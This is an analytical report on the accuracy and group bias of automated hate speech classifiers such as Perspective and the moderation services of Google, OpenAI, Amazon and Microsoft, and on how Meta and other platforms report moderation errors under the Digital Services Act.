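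| Perspective | 1%, 75% | 22%, 55% | 3%, 21% | 42%, 21% |

The table omits OpenAI's results on ToxiGen because the published accuracy of 70% does not match the published error rates, which imply about 81%.

On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful sentences but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. Google's service had the opposite problem on Civil Comments, where it wrongly flagged 58.4% of non-toxic comments but missed only 1.8% of toxic ones.

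The two services' errors would also need different remedies. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones, but most hateful sentences scored below the audit's threshold. A customer worried about implicit hate could catch more of it by lowering the threshold. Google's AUC on Civil Comments was only 67.4%, so a higher threshold would have prevented many wrong flags but caused more misses.

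A service's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another. Perspective had an AUC of 97.2% on Civil Comments, within the 97% to 99% range that Jigsaw reports from its own tests, but only 73.9% on SBIC and 70.2% on HateXplain. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, so that dataset probably resembles the text it used to develop Perspective.

About half the texts in each test were hateful or toxic, so the services' precision would be lower in ordinary use, where such texts are rarer. Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments give a precision of 92% in the test. Only about 8% of comments in the full collection are toxic, and at that prevalence the same error rates would give a precision of 52%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 11%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the test used only comments on which all annotators had agreed.

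### Which groups the errors affect

Hartmann and colleagues compared eight groups using pinned AUC. This metric has a known weakness, but it matters less here because each group had equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The services were generally most accurate on texts about women and less accurate on those about LGBTQ, disabled and Jewish people. They often missed implicit hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service in particular missed hate against Asian and Latino people.

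The most extreme result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the other 200.

In the second experiment, the team swapped identity terms in about 35,000 sentences. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. "Gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with its counterpart, while "LGBTQ+" and similar umbrella terms raised them by about 0.05. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores on every service. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

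Terms for Asian and Latino people often scored lower than "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect the training data contained too few examples of hate against these groups. That would also help explain the misses, but nobody can check this without access to the data. A few of the swaps also paired poorly matched terms, such as "Arabic" and "Christian".

Google's service had very high false positive rates for some religious groups, yet replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changed its scores little. One possible explanation is that the service also returns scores for topics such as religion, health and finance. If the audit counted these as signs of hate, a harmless sentence about either religion or about disability could count as a false positive. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "tax" and "weapon", which fits this explanation. The false positive rates are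 therefore weak evidence of how the service would perform if a customer used only its toxicity score.

The third experiment used a method called SHAP to look for the words behind each error. SHAP hides different combinations of words and calculates how much each word contributes to the score. Identity terms such as "gay" and "Jews" made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "brave" made hateful texts less likely to be flagged.

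Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Perspective's most common type of false positive was harmless uses of slurs (23%). Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of false positives at every service. Of the hate speech that the services missed, 19% to 28% was implicit, and another 8% to 15% used an unfamiliar name for the targeted group.

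While sorting the errors, the readers saw which words SHAP had highlighted, which may have made them more likely to attribute errors to identity terms. They also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. Depending on the service, they judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses harmless and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. The miss rates in the table are therefore approximate, especially for ToxiGen, where such doubts were more common.

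### A representative day on Twitter

Test sets like these over-represent hate, and certain kinds of hate in particular. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues instead drew random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They labelled 240,000 tweets: 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. They then tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and several models that anyone can download.

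The testers measured average precision by sorting the tweets from highest to lowest score, calculating the precision at each hateful tweet, and averaging the results. If the only three hateful tweets are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 60%.

Across models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck and 40% on existing hate speech datasets, but 9.4% on HateDay. The table shows some of Perspective's results.

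| Language or country | Existing datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| India | 61.9% | – | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | – | 8.6% |

Part of the drop in average precision from HateCheck to HateDay comes from the lower prevalence of hate in HateDay. A random ordering has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which is above two-thirds in HateCheck and averages 0.7% in HateDay. Prevalence also complicates comparisons between places. Hate made up 0.4% of the English tweets and 1.7% of the Indian ones, and Perspective's average precision was about 25 times that of a random ordering on both. Its higher score for India therefore does not show that it detected hate better there. The results for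 Kenya are especially uncertain because that sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

The rarity of hate speech was one problem. Another was that many of the highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, as in the 2026 study of the same day's tweets. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech or were replies whose meaning depended on a missing conversation.

The best models also missed some targets more than others. Hate based on politics was over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples and hate based on gender in 7, while hate based on religion was under-represented in 10. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where the targets covered by academic datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples had no significant effect. These results suggest that developers should collect different examples rather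 than more of them, but 12 samples are too few to be sure. A platform whose rules do not protect political affiliation would also count some of the political misses as correct decisions.

Finding most of the hate with these models would take a lot of human review. If reviewers read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Reading the top 10% would raise this to between 70% and 90%, except in Turkish, where it would be 40%. In English, the top 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day. Platforms with better private models, or with reports from users, might need fewer reviews.

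### Drag queens and German speakers

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts had higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. One reason was that Perspective did not distinguish real insults from mock impoliteness, the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility.

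White nationalists can also call for segregation in polite language that a toxicity score may miss. Average scores for accounts do not show how many tweets a website would have removed, so the study shows a serious misreading but does not measure its effect on users. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that such errors can limit queer people's participation in communities that help them cope with alienation.

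A larger study, *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023), found a bias against German. It compared tweets from 11 European countries and found a median toxicity score of 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To test whether the language itself raised the scores, the team translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The German versions typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a website would have removed ten times more of the tweets in German than in translation.

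Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, although machine translation can soften insults. Ten values accounted for more than a tenth of the German scores, whereas scores in other languages were spread smoothly. This pattern suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues ruled out letters such as "ä" and "ö" as the cause and found no particular words that explained it.

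The same bias appeared in summaries of Wikipedia articles. Most of these summaries scored too low in both languages for any website to have acted on them, so the harm is concentrated in texts that were already close to the threshold for action.

A service can score posts in one language too high and still rank them reasonably well. In HateDay, Perspective had a higher average precision in German than in English, although that test used a different score. A website with only German posts could compensate by raising its threshold, but a multilingual website with a single threshold would remove too many German posts.

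The direction of the bias varies by language. In *From One to Many* (2024), 34 of 50 toxic sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A website that used the same threshold for both languages would probably leave the Hindi insult up.

### Perspective as a measuring instrument

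Errors in Perspective matter beyond moderation because researchers also used it to measure toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

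Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It was free, fast and eventually available in 18 languages. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. As more researchers used it, others had a reason to use it too, so that their results would be comparable.

But Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective without giving customers version numbers, so researchers could not tell whether a new result reflected a change in the texts or in the model. One team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which nearly halved the number of toxic prompts with no change in wording. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark. Retraining may have improved Perspective, since slurs and coded language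 evolve, but it made old and new scores incomparable.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A long comment that began politely and ended with a threat could get a low score. The published definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions.

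Some researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score to measure other concepts, such as political incivility. In a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 for incivility. Perspective's scores may be more useful when combined. *Profiling digital hate* (Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes, 2026) uses several of them to measure incivility and intolerance as distinct concepts.

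Developers have used Perspective both to filter training text for language models and to evaluate the models' output, which is circular. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of African American English (AAE), the filter will remove too much of it, and the resulting model may understand the dialect badly. Evaluating the output with Perspective cannot reveal what the filter removed, and may even score the model better for avoiding AAE.

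Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool. It is not offering customers direct help with switching. On *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support page for the forum software Discourse, users who asked about a replacement were advised to use general language models.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old texts to check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so some records may become unusable if the original posts disappear. It can help researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective, but it can't provide scores for new sentences, so they can't use it to test further identity swaps.

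Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor. It should have numbered versions, a stated scope and separate results for each language, and take account of who is speaking and to whom. Its scores should reflect how much people agree about a text. The other requirements concern governance and include independence from the systems it evaluates, outside audits, and funding that doesn't depend on one company.

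They found no existing classifier that meets even the first two requirements. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and has a similar definition of toxicity. The model name in OpenAI's service, "omni-moderation-latest", can refer to different models over time. Models that follow a policy prompt let researchers choose their own definition, but they must then record every change to the prompt.

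Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Researchers have found fewer problems with some competing services, but they have also had less information about them.

### Auditing with few queries

Services that change without notice need repeated audits, and each audit takes many queries if it covers many groups and languages. Large gaps between groups can still be detected with relatively few queries. Suppose a service wrongly flags 10% of permitted posts about one group and 20% about another. With about 200 permitted posts per group, an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates were 10% and 12%, the auditor would need about 3,800 posts per group for the same chance. Identity swaps can reduce these numbers.

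Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, offer a method for choosing the most informative queries. It estimates the difference between two groups' AUCs, starting from a pool of comments that people have already labelled for toxicity and group:

1. The auditor sends the service a small sample from both groups.
2. An algorithm trains two stand-in models whose scores must be close to the service's on those comments. One has the largest AUC gap it can find under that condition and the other the smallest.
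3. The auditor queries the comments on which the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. The algorithm retrains the stand-ins with the new scores, and the process repeats until their gaps are close enough.

For example, if the stand-ins have gaps of 0.06 and 0.22, the estimate is the midpoint, 0.14, with a margin of 0.08 either way. With more queries, the stand-ins can differ less, so the margin shrinks.

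In a test on Civil Comments, the method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling from each group needed 5,956. A version that used the stand-ins but did not choose its queries needed 457, so most of the reduction came from the stand-ins. For an error below 0.05, the full method needed 80 queries and ordinary sampling needed 452.

The researchers ran the hate speech test on their own classifier, not a commercial service, and deliberately trained it to be biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. A second test used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to predict occupations from biographies. The gap was smaller in that test, and so was the saving in queries (340 instead of 1,748).

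In both tests, the researchers could calculate the true gap and see when the estimate came close to it. A real auditor would have only the margin to judge the estimate by, and the margin could be misleading if the stand-ins could not imitate the service. The method reduces the number of queries but not the amount of labelling, since it used about 50,000 labelled comments.

The method estimates an AUC gap, so it would not detect a bias that raises all of one group's scores equally. An auditor with 500 queries might therefore use some to estimate the AUC gap and the rest to test identity swaps or measure error rates at a likely threshold.

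### What outsiders cannot see

An audit of a scoring service does not show which threshold a website uses, so the website's error rates may differ from the published ones. Jigsaw published guidance on choosing thresholds, while OpenAI said only that customers should choose them carefully, and Amazon and Microsoft gave no guidance. Auditors could publish error rates for a range of thresholds, so that customers could look up the rates for the threshold they use.

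Platforms may also combine the services' scores with other information, such as the surrounding conversation, the poster's history and user reports, none of which these tests included. This information might keep a platform from wrongly removing a joke between friends, or it might add a new bias if hostile users report one group more often.

Human review can change the result just as much. Suppose a service wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts about one group and 10% about another. If reviewers reverse 90% of these flags for both groups, the platform wrongly removes 2% and 1% of the harmless posts. If reviewers trust the service more on posts about the first group and reverse only half of those flags, the platform wrongly removes 10% and 1%. An outside audit of the service would find the same error rates in both cases. Jigsaw advised customers against full automation, but reviewers who see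 a high score may defer to it.

The 2024 results also describe the services as they were then. Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their first two experiments that summer, but the OpenAI model they tested had a different name from the current one. Fasching and Lelkes later found large disagreements between services too, though they used artificial sentences.

The largest platforms mostly use private classifiers that outsiders cannot query. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. According to *Lost in Moderation*, that right does not extend to separate providers such as Jigsaw, so an independent audit of a scoring service depends on whatever access the company chooses to sell or give away.

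## Platform records: enforcement figures, policy changes and internal documents

Most evidence about the largest platforms' private classifiers comes from leaked documents, commissioned reviews and the platforms' own enforcement reports. Meta's records are the most extensive, and they cover January 2025, when the company chose to remove fewer harmless posts, accepting that it would catch fewer harmful ones.

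### Race-blind rules at Facebook

In 2019 Facebook's hate speech rules were race-blind, treating an attack on white people exactly like an attack on Black people. In July 2020 NBC News described a leaked internal chart from 2019 that compared the hate speech Facebook's software removed with the hate speech users reported. The software removed proportionally more attacks on white people than users reported, and proportionally fewer attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people. The chart suggests target bias in enforcement, although user reports are not a neutral standard because some groups may report more readily than others.

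The Washington Post described further documents in December 2020 and November 2021. According to one from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech that Facebook took down expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, although the period this figure covers is unclear. One reason was that the software had become good at finding mild, common remarks such as "men are pigs" but was worse at finding rarer, more serious abuse. Facebook had also stopped the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because the software could not tell hateful uses from friendly ones. This protected people who use reclaimed slurs but also left racist abuse up.

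Facebook responded with a project called "worst of the worst". Engineers changed the software to prioritize the most harmful abuse, including slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. The software also stopped automatically deleting contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. The rules still banned those remarks, and users could still report them. In effect, Facebook treated missing some kinds of hate speech as a worse error than missing others. Executives did not adopt all of the researchers' proposals. Facebook published no error rates by target group, so outsiders cannot tell how much the project helped.

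Facebook's public figures at the time did little to reveal the problem. The company emphasised its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its software found before anyone reported it. According to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*, this rate reached 95% in the second quarter of 2020, up from 88.8% a quarter earlier. A platform can have a high proactive rate and still miss almost all hate speech. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 40, of which its software found 38, the proactive rate is 95% even though 960 posts stay up. In 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed an internal estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook replied that prevalence, the share of content views that are views of hate speech, was a better measure of what users experience.

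### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram had removed their posts. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which published its findings in September 2022. BSR found more over-blocking of Arabic posts than Hebrew posts, relative to the number of users. It attributed under-blocking of Hebrew posts largely to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

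BSR also thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because Palestinian Arabic is less common and the training labels came from reviewers who did not always understand it. Meta did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who spoke the right dialect, so reviewers' misunderstandings could end up in the training data.

Meta's policies, as well as its classifiers, contributed to the difference. Its rules against praising organisations such as Hamas, which partly reflect US law, affected Palestinians more than Israelis. BSR found no intent to discriminate but concluded that the policies and their enforcement had unequal effects. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier. The published review does not give error rates, so readers can tell the direction of the bias but not its size.

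### The change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that its software would stop searching for less severe violations and would wait for users to report them. The company also raised the confidence threshold its systems had to meet before removing a post. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful content as a result. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Meta's handling of hateful content shifted from proactive enforcement to reliance on user reports.

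Facebook removed 5.8 million items as hate speech between October and December 2024 and 1.2 million between July and September 2025, a drop of 79%. When an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked for a plausible explanation in July 2026, Meta's policy director Benjamin Good said he did not know and did not want to speculate.

Meta has emphasised the fall in enforcement mistakes. It reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved these mistakes in the United States, and in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that the reduction had passed 75%. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, an automated news summary, gives a global reduction of more than 90% by the third quarter.

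A platform can achieve such reductions just by removing fewer posts. The table shows invented figures for a platform with 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of which break its rules.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Posts wrongly removed | 1,350 | 200 |
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | 0.135% | 0.02% |
| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 15% | 10% |
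| Rule-breaking posts left up | 2,350 | 8,200 |

This platform could announce that it had cut mistaken removals by 85%. Most of that drop comes from removing fewer posts, because even if 15% of the 2,000 removals had still been wrong, mistaken removals would have fallen by 78%. Over the same period, the number of rule-breaking posts left up more than tripled.

Meta's own figures suggest something similar. When the company announced the change, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. By the third quarter of 2025, its estimate was about one in ten. Removals had therefore become somewhat more accurate at best, a much smaller improvement than a 75% fall in mistakes might suggest. Whatever its cause, the fall still benefited people whose harmless posts stayed up. Social Media Today noted of the second-quarter figures that less enforcement inevitably means fewer mistakes.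 It also found that Meta was acting on less bullying and detecting less of it before users reported it.

### What "less than 0.1%" means

In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Both statements can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of all content. Similarly, the invented platform above wrongly removed 0.02% of all posts after its change, although one in ten of its removals was a mistake.

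Since almost all content is permitted, the figure of 0.1% is close to a false positive rate, the chance that Meta removes a permitted post by mistake. The precision is more informative for someone whose post Meta has removed, because it implies that about one in ten removals is a mistake. Neither figure includes the harmful posts that Meta missed.

To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of the posts it has removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check a post, with a third deciding if they disagree. This catches random slips by reviewers but not a mistake they all share, such as taking a friendly expression in African American English for an insult. If the original reviewer and the people checking the sample all misread the post, Meta counts the removal as correct.

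The overall precision figure is also a very poor measure of precision on hate speech. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter. The 1.2 million removals for hateful conduct in the third quarter of 2025 would be about 1% of even 100 million. If all of them had been wrong, overall precision would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

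Meta's method for counting wrong removals requires a separate precision estimate for each type of violation, unless the sample is too small, so the company may already have one for hateful conduct. For that policy, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts, but not precision. Publishing the estimate would be a simple improvement. Splitting it by language and target group would be even more useful, but would require larger samples.

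Meta's more recent figures show little change on Facebook and some improvement on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Averages can also hide short failures, such as a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

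### Whether hate speech increased

Meta maintains that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas after its January 2025 policy changes. Exceptions included violent content and bullying on Facebook, which both increased in the first data after the changes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published an analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased moderation. Violent threats quadrupled, harassment more than doubled, and racist and gendered abuse also increased, according to *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. Meta replied that it had not seen the CCDH report before publication and that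 the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

These claims can both be true. If comments aimed at these lawmakers received one in every 10,000 views on Facebook, and the share of those views that went to threats rose from 0.5% to 2%, prevalence across the whole platform would rise by 0.00015 percentage points. Meta publishes prevalence in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so even this fourfold increase would not show in its figures. Threats also fall under a different policy from hateful conduct.

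The CCDH comparison shows that the abuse rose after Meta's change, but not that the change caused it. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the same month, and political violence in the United States continued through the year. Members of Congress may therefore have attracted more comments, and angrier ones, whatever Meta's rules were. It would have helped to compare comments about the same lawmakers on a platform that kept its rules. If threats had risen much less there, Meta's change would be a more likely cause.

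At the same time, Meta relaxed its rules on what people may say about gender and sexual identity, ended its US fact-checking programme and introduced user-written notes. Researchers who treat January 2025 as a natural experiment (a change they did not design) therefore cannot separate the effect of the higher threshold from that of the relaxed rules or the reduced searching.

The narrower rules also make Meta's prevalence figures harder to compare over time. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views go to hateful posts under the old rules, and the new rules permit two of those ten. If exposure to every kind of hateful post then rises by a quarter, the new count is 8 × 1.25 = 10, the same as before. Prevalence would appear stable although people saw more of everything the old rules had banned. Meta could check for this by labeling the same samples under both sets of rules.

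### Meta's reply on antisemitism

At the royal commission, Good denied that the changes had led to more antisemitic content. He said they were meant to let people say on Meta's platforms what they could say in Congress or on the news. He also described complaints, made after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, from Jewish users whose posts against antisemitism Meta had wrongly removed. Less automatic enforcement could be an improvement for these users.

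When Meta waits for reports, some harmful content stays up because nobody reports it, as Good agreed. Members of a closed group who share a prejudice may not report each other's posts. Reports also help only if Meta acts on them. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group, reported hateful and extremist posts to Instagram and found that 93% stayed up. The League chose the posts itself, so some may have been allowed under Meta's rules, but the result casts doubt on reports as a substitute for detection.

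Meta's published prevalence figures cannot settle the dispute because they cover hateful conduct as a whole. If antisemitic posts received 5% of views of hateful conduct and those views then doubled, overall prevalence would rise only from, say, 0.020% to 0.021%. Meta said it was monitoring unreported content "very carefully", but it has not published results by target group that would let anyone check.

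### When the measuring instrument changes

Prevalence estimates also depend on how reviewers label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. In the following quarter, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta again attributed to retraining. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) contains an earlier case involving violent content on Facebook.

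Retraining reviewers can thus raise a prevalence figure by about half even if users see exactly the same posts. It could also hide a real change, for example if reviewers became more lenient while hate speech increased. Meta has not reported such an effect for hateful conduct, but it also estimates prevalence for that policy from labelled samples. If reviewers with the old training and reviewers with the new training labelled the same sample, the results would show how much of a change in the figure comes from the labelling.

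In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next enforcement report showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the drop to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement, but the change in how it measures prevalence may also explain some of it.

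The risk is greatest if similar models both remove posts and measure what is left. Suppose 100 hateful posts include 40 that use coded language the model cannot recognise. The model removes 50 of the other 60, leaving 50 hateful posts up. Human labellers who understood the code would count all 50, while the model would count 10. Meta did not specify in its announcement which models do the measuring or how often people check them. A random sample labelled only by people would make the new figures easier to trust.

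### Language models take over review work

Also in March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the previous ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, the new systems detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with more than 60% fewer mistakes. The other published examples concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. None of the examples concerned hate speech, where context and the speaker's identity matter more.

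According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. Meta also lists fairness among its criteria but does not publish the tests or how large a gap between groups it would accept. People still make the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts.

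Meta's shift to AI content review has been fast. The company cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026 and moved another 7,000 employees to other roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the cuts included platform safety staff. In June the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of its review work by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, adds that AI was already doing half of this work.

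Meta's target of replacing 90% of content moderation with AI refers to work rather than staff. It applies only to specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The remaining 10% could include most of the difficult hate speech decisions or very few of them, depending on how Meta chooses which posts go to human reviewers.

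On 25 November 2026, Aisha Down reported in the Guardian that Meta employees were worried about the results. One employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also said that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

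Both accounts could be accurate. If human reviewers made 70 mistakes on English posts and 30 on posts in other languages, and the new system made 45 on English posts and 42 on the others, total mistakes would fall by 13% but mistakes outside English would rise by 40%. Meta's statement includes no starting error rate and no figures by language, policy or target group. A fall of 13% from an error rate of 20% would still leave more than one decision in six wrong. The employees see failures at first hand, but not necessarily a representative sample of decisions.

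Counts from outside groups are too rough to settle the matter. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the cases are not limited to hate speech, and the number may have grown partly because more people knew where to report them.

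The Oversight Board may be able to say more because it has early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's new system. It is also preparing guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, asks for public comments on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders could audit them. It also asks about languages with few digital resources. The inquiry would be most useful for studying bias if Meta allowed the Board to publish error rates by language and target group.

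### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. In the first reports, each company chose its own indicator. Since the second half of 2025, a common template has required accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations that a system catches). Platforms must give these figures only overall and by language, so they can comply without reporting an error rate for hate speech.

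Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that Facebook removed 923,388 posts and comments in the EU for hateful conduct in the first half of 2025. Software made 49% of these removals, compared with 81% of removals for all reasons. Facebook also reduced the distribution of about 48,000 posts under the same policy, almost always automatically. Users complained about 197,216 hateful conduct removals, and Facebook restored 22,804 items.

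The report's indicator of accuracy was the share of automated removals, across all types of violation, that Facebook later reversed. This share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%, lower than for any language on Facebook, probably because it includes disabled accounts and other actions that the language figures leave out.

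A higher reversal rate can result from more users appealing successfully rather than from worse moderation. Suppose Facebook automatically removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 200 of the removals in each language are mistakes. If 60% of the users affected by these mistakes appeal successfully in the first language and 30% in the second, the reversal rates are 12% and 6%. The second language appears to have half the error rate, but only because fewer of its mistakes are corrected. Meta acknowledges that some restored posts were not mistakes and that some mistakes are never reversed.

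Platforms still report differently under the new template, which should have made them easier to compare. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports from eight platforms. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave figures by language, and X covered seven of the 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

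Even the overall figures are hard to compare. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the tested items broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
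| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |

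TikTok seems to have calculated its figures from items that almost all broke the rules, perhaps because its systems or users had already flagged them. Such a sample would omit most unnoticed violations, which makes high recall much easier to achieve. Facebook may have used a more demanding test, so its recall of 52% may not be comparable with TikTok's 94%. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions.

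Facebook's accuracy of 100% is also uninformative, because violations are so rare. Its precision of 96% is higher than the global figure of about 91% that Meta published for mid-2026. The two precision figures are easy to confuse, but they cover different periods, regions and kinds of enforcement, so they don't necessarily conflict.

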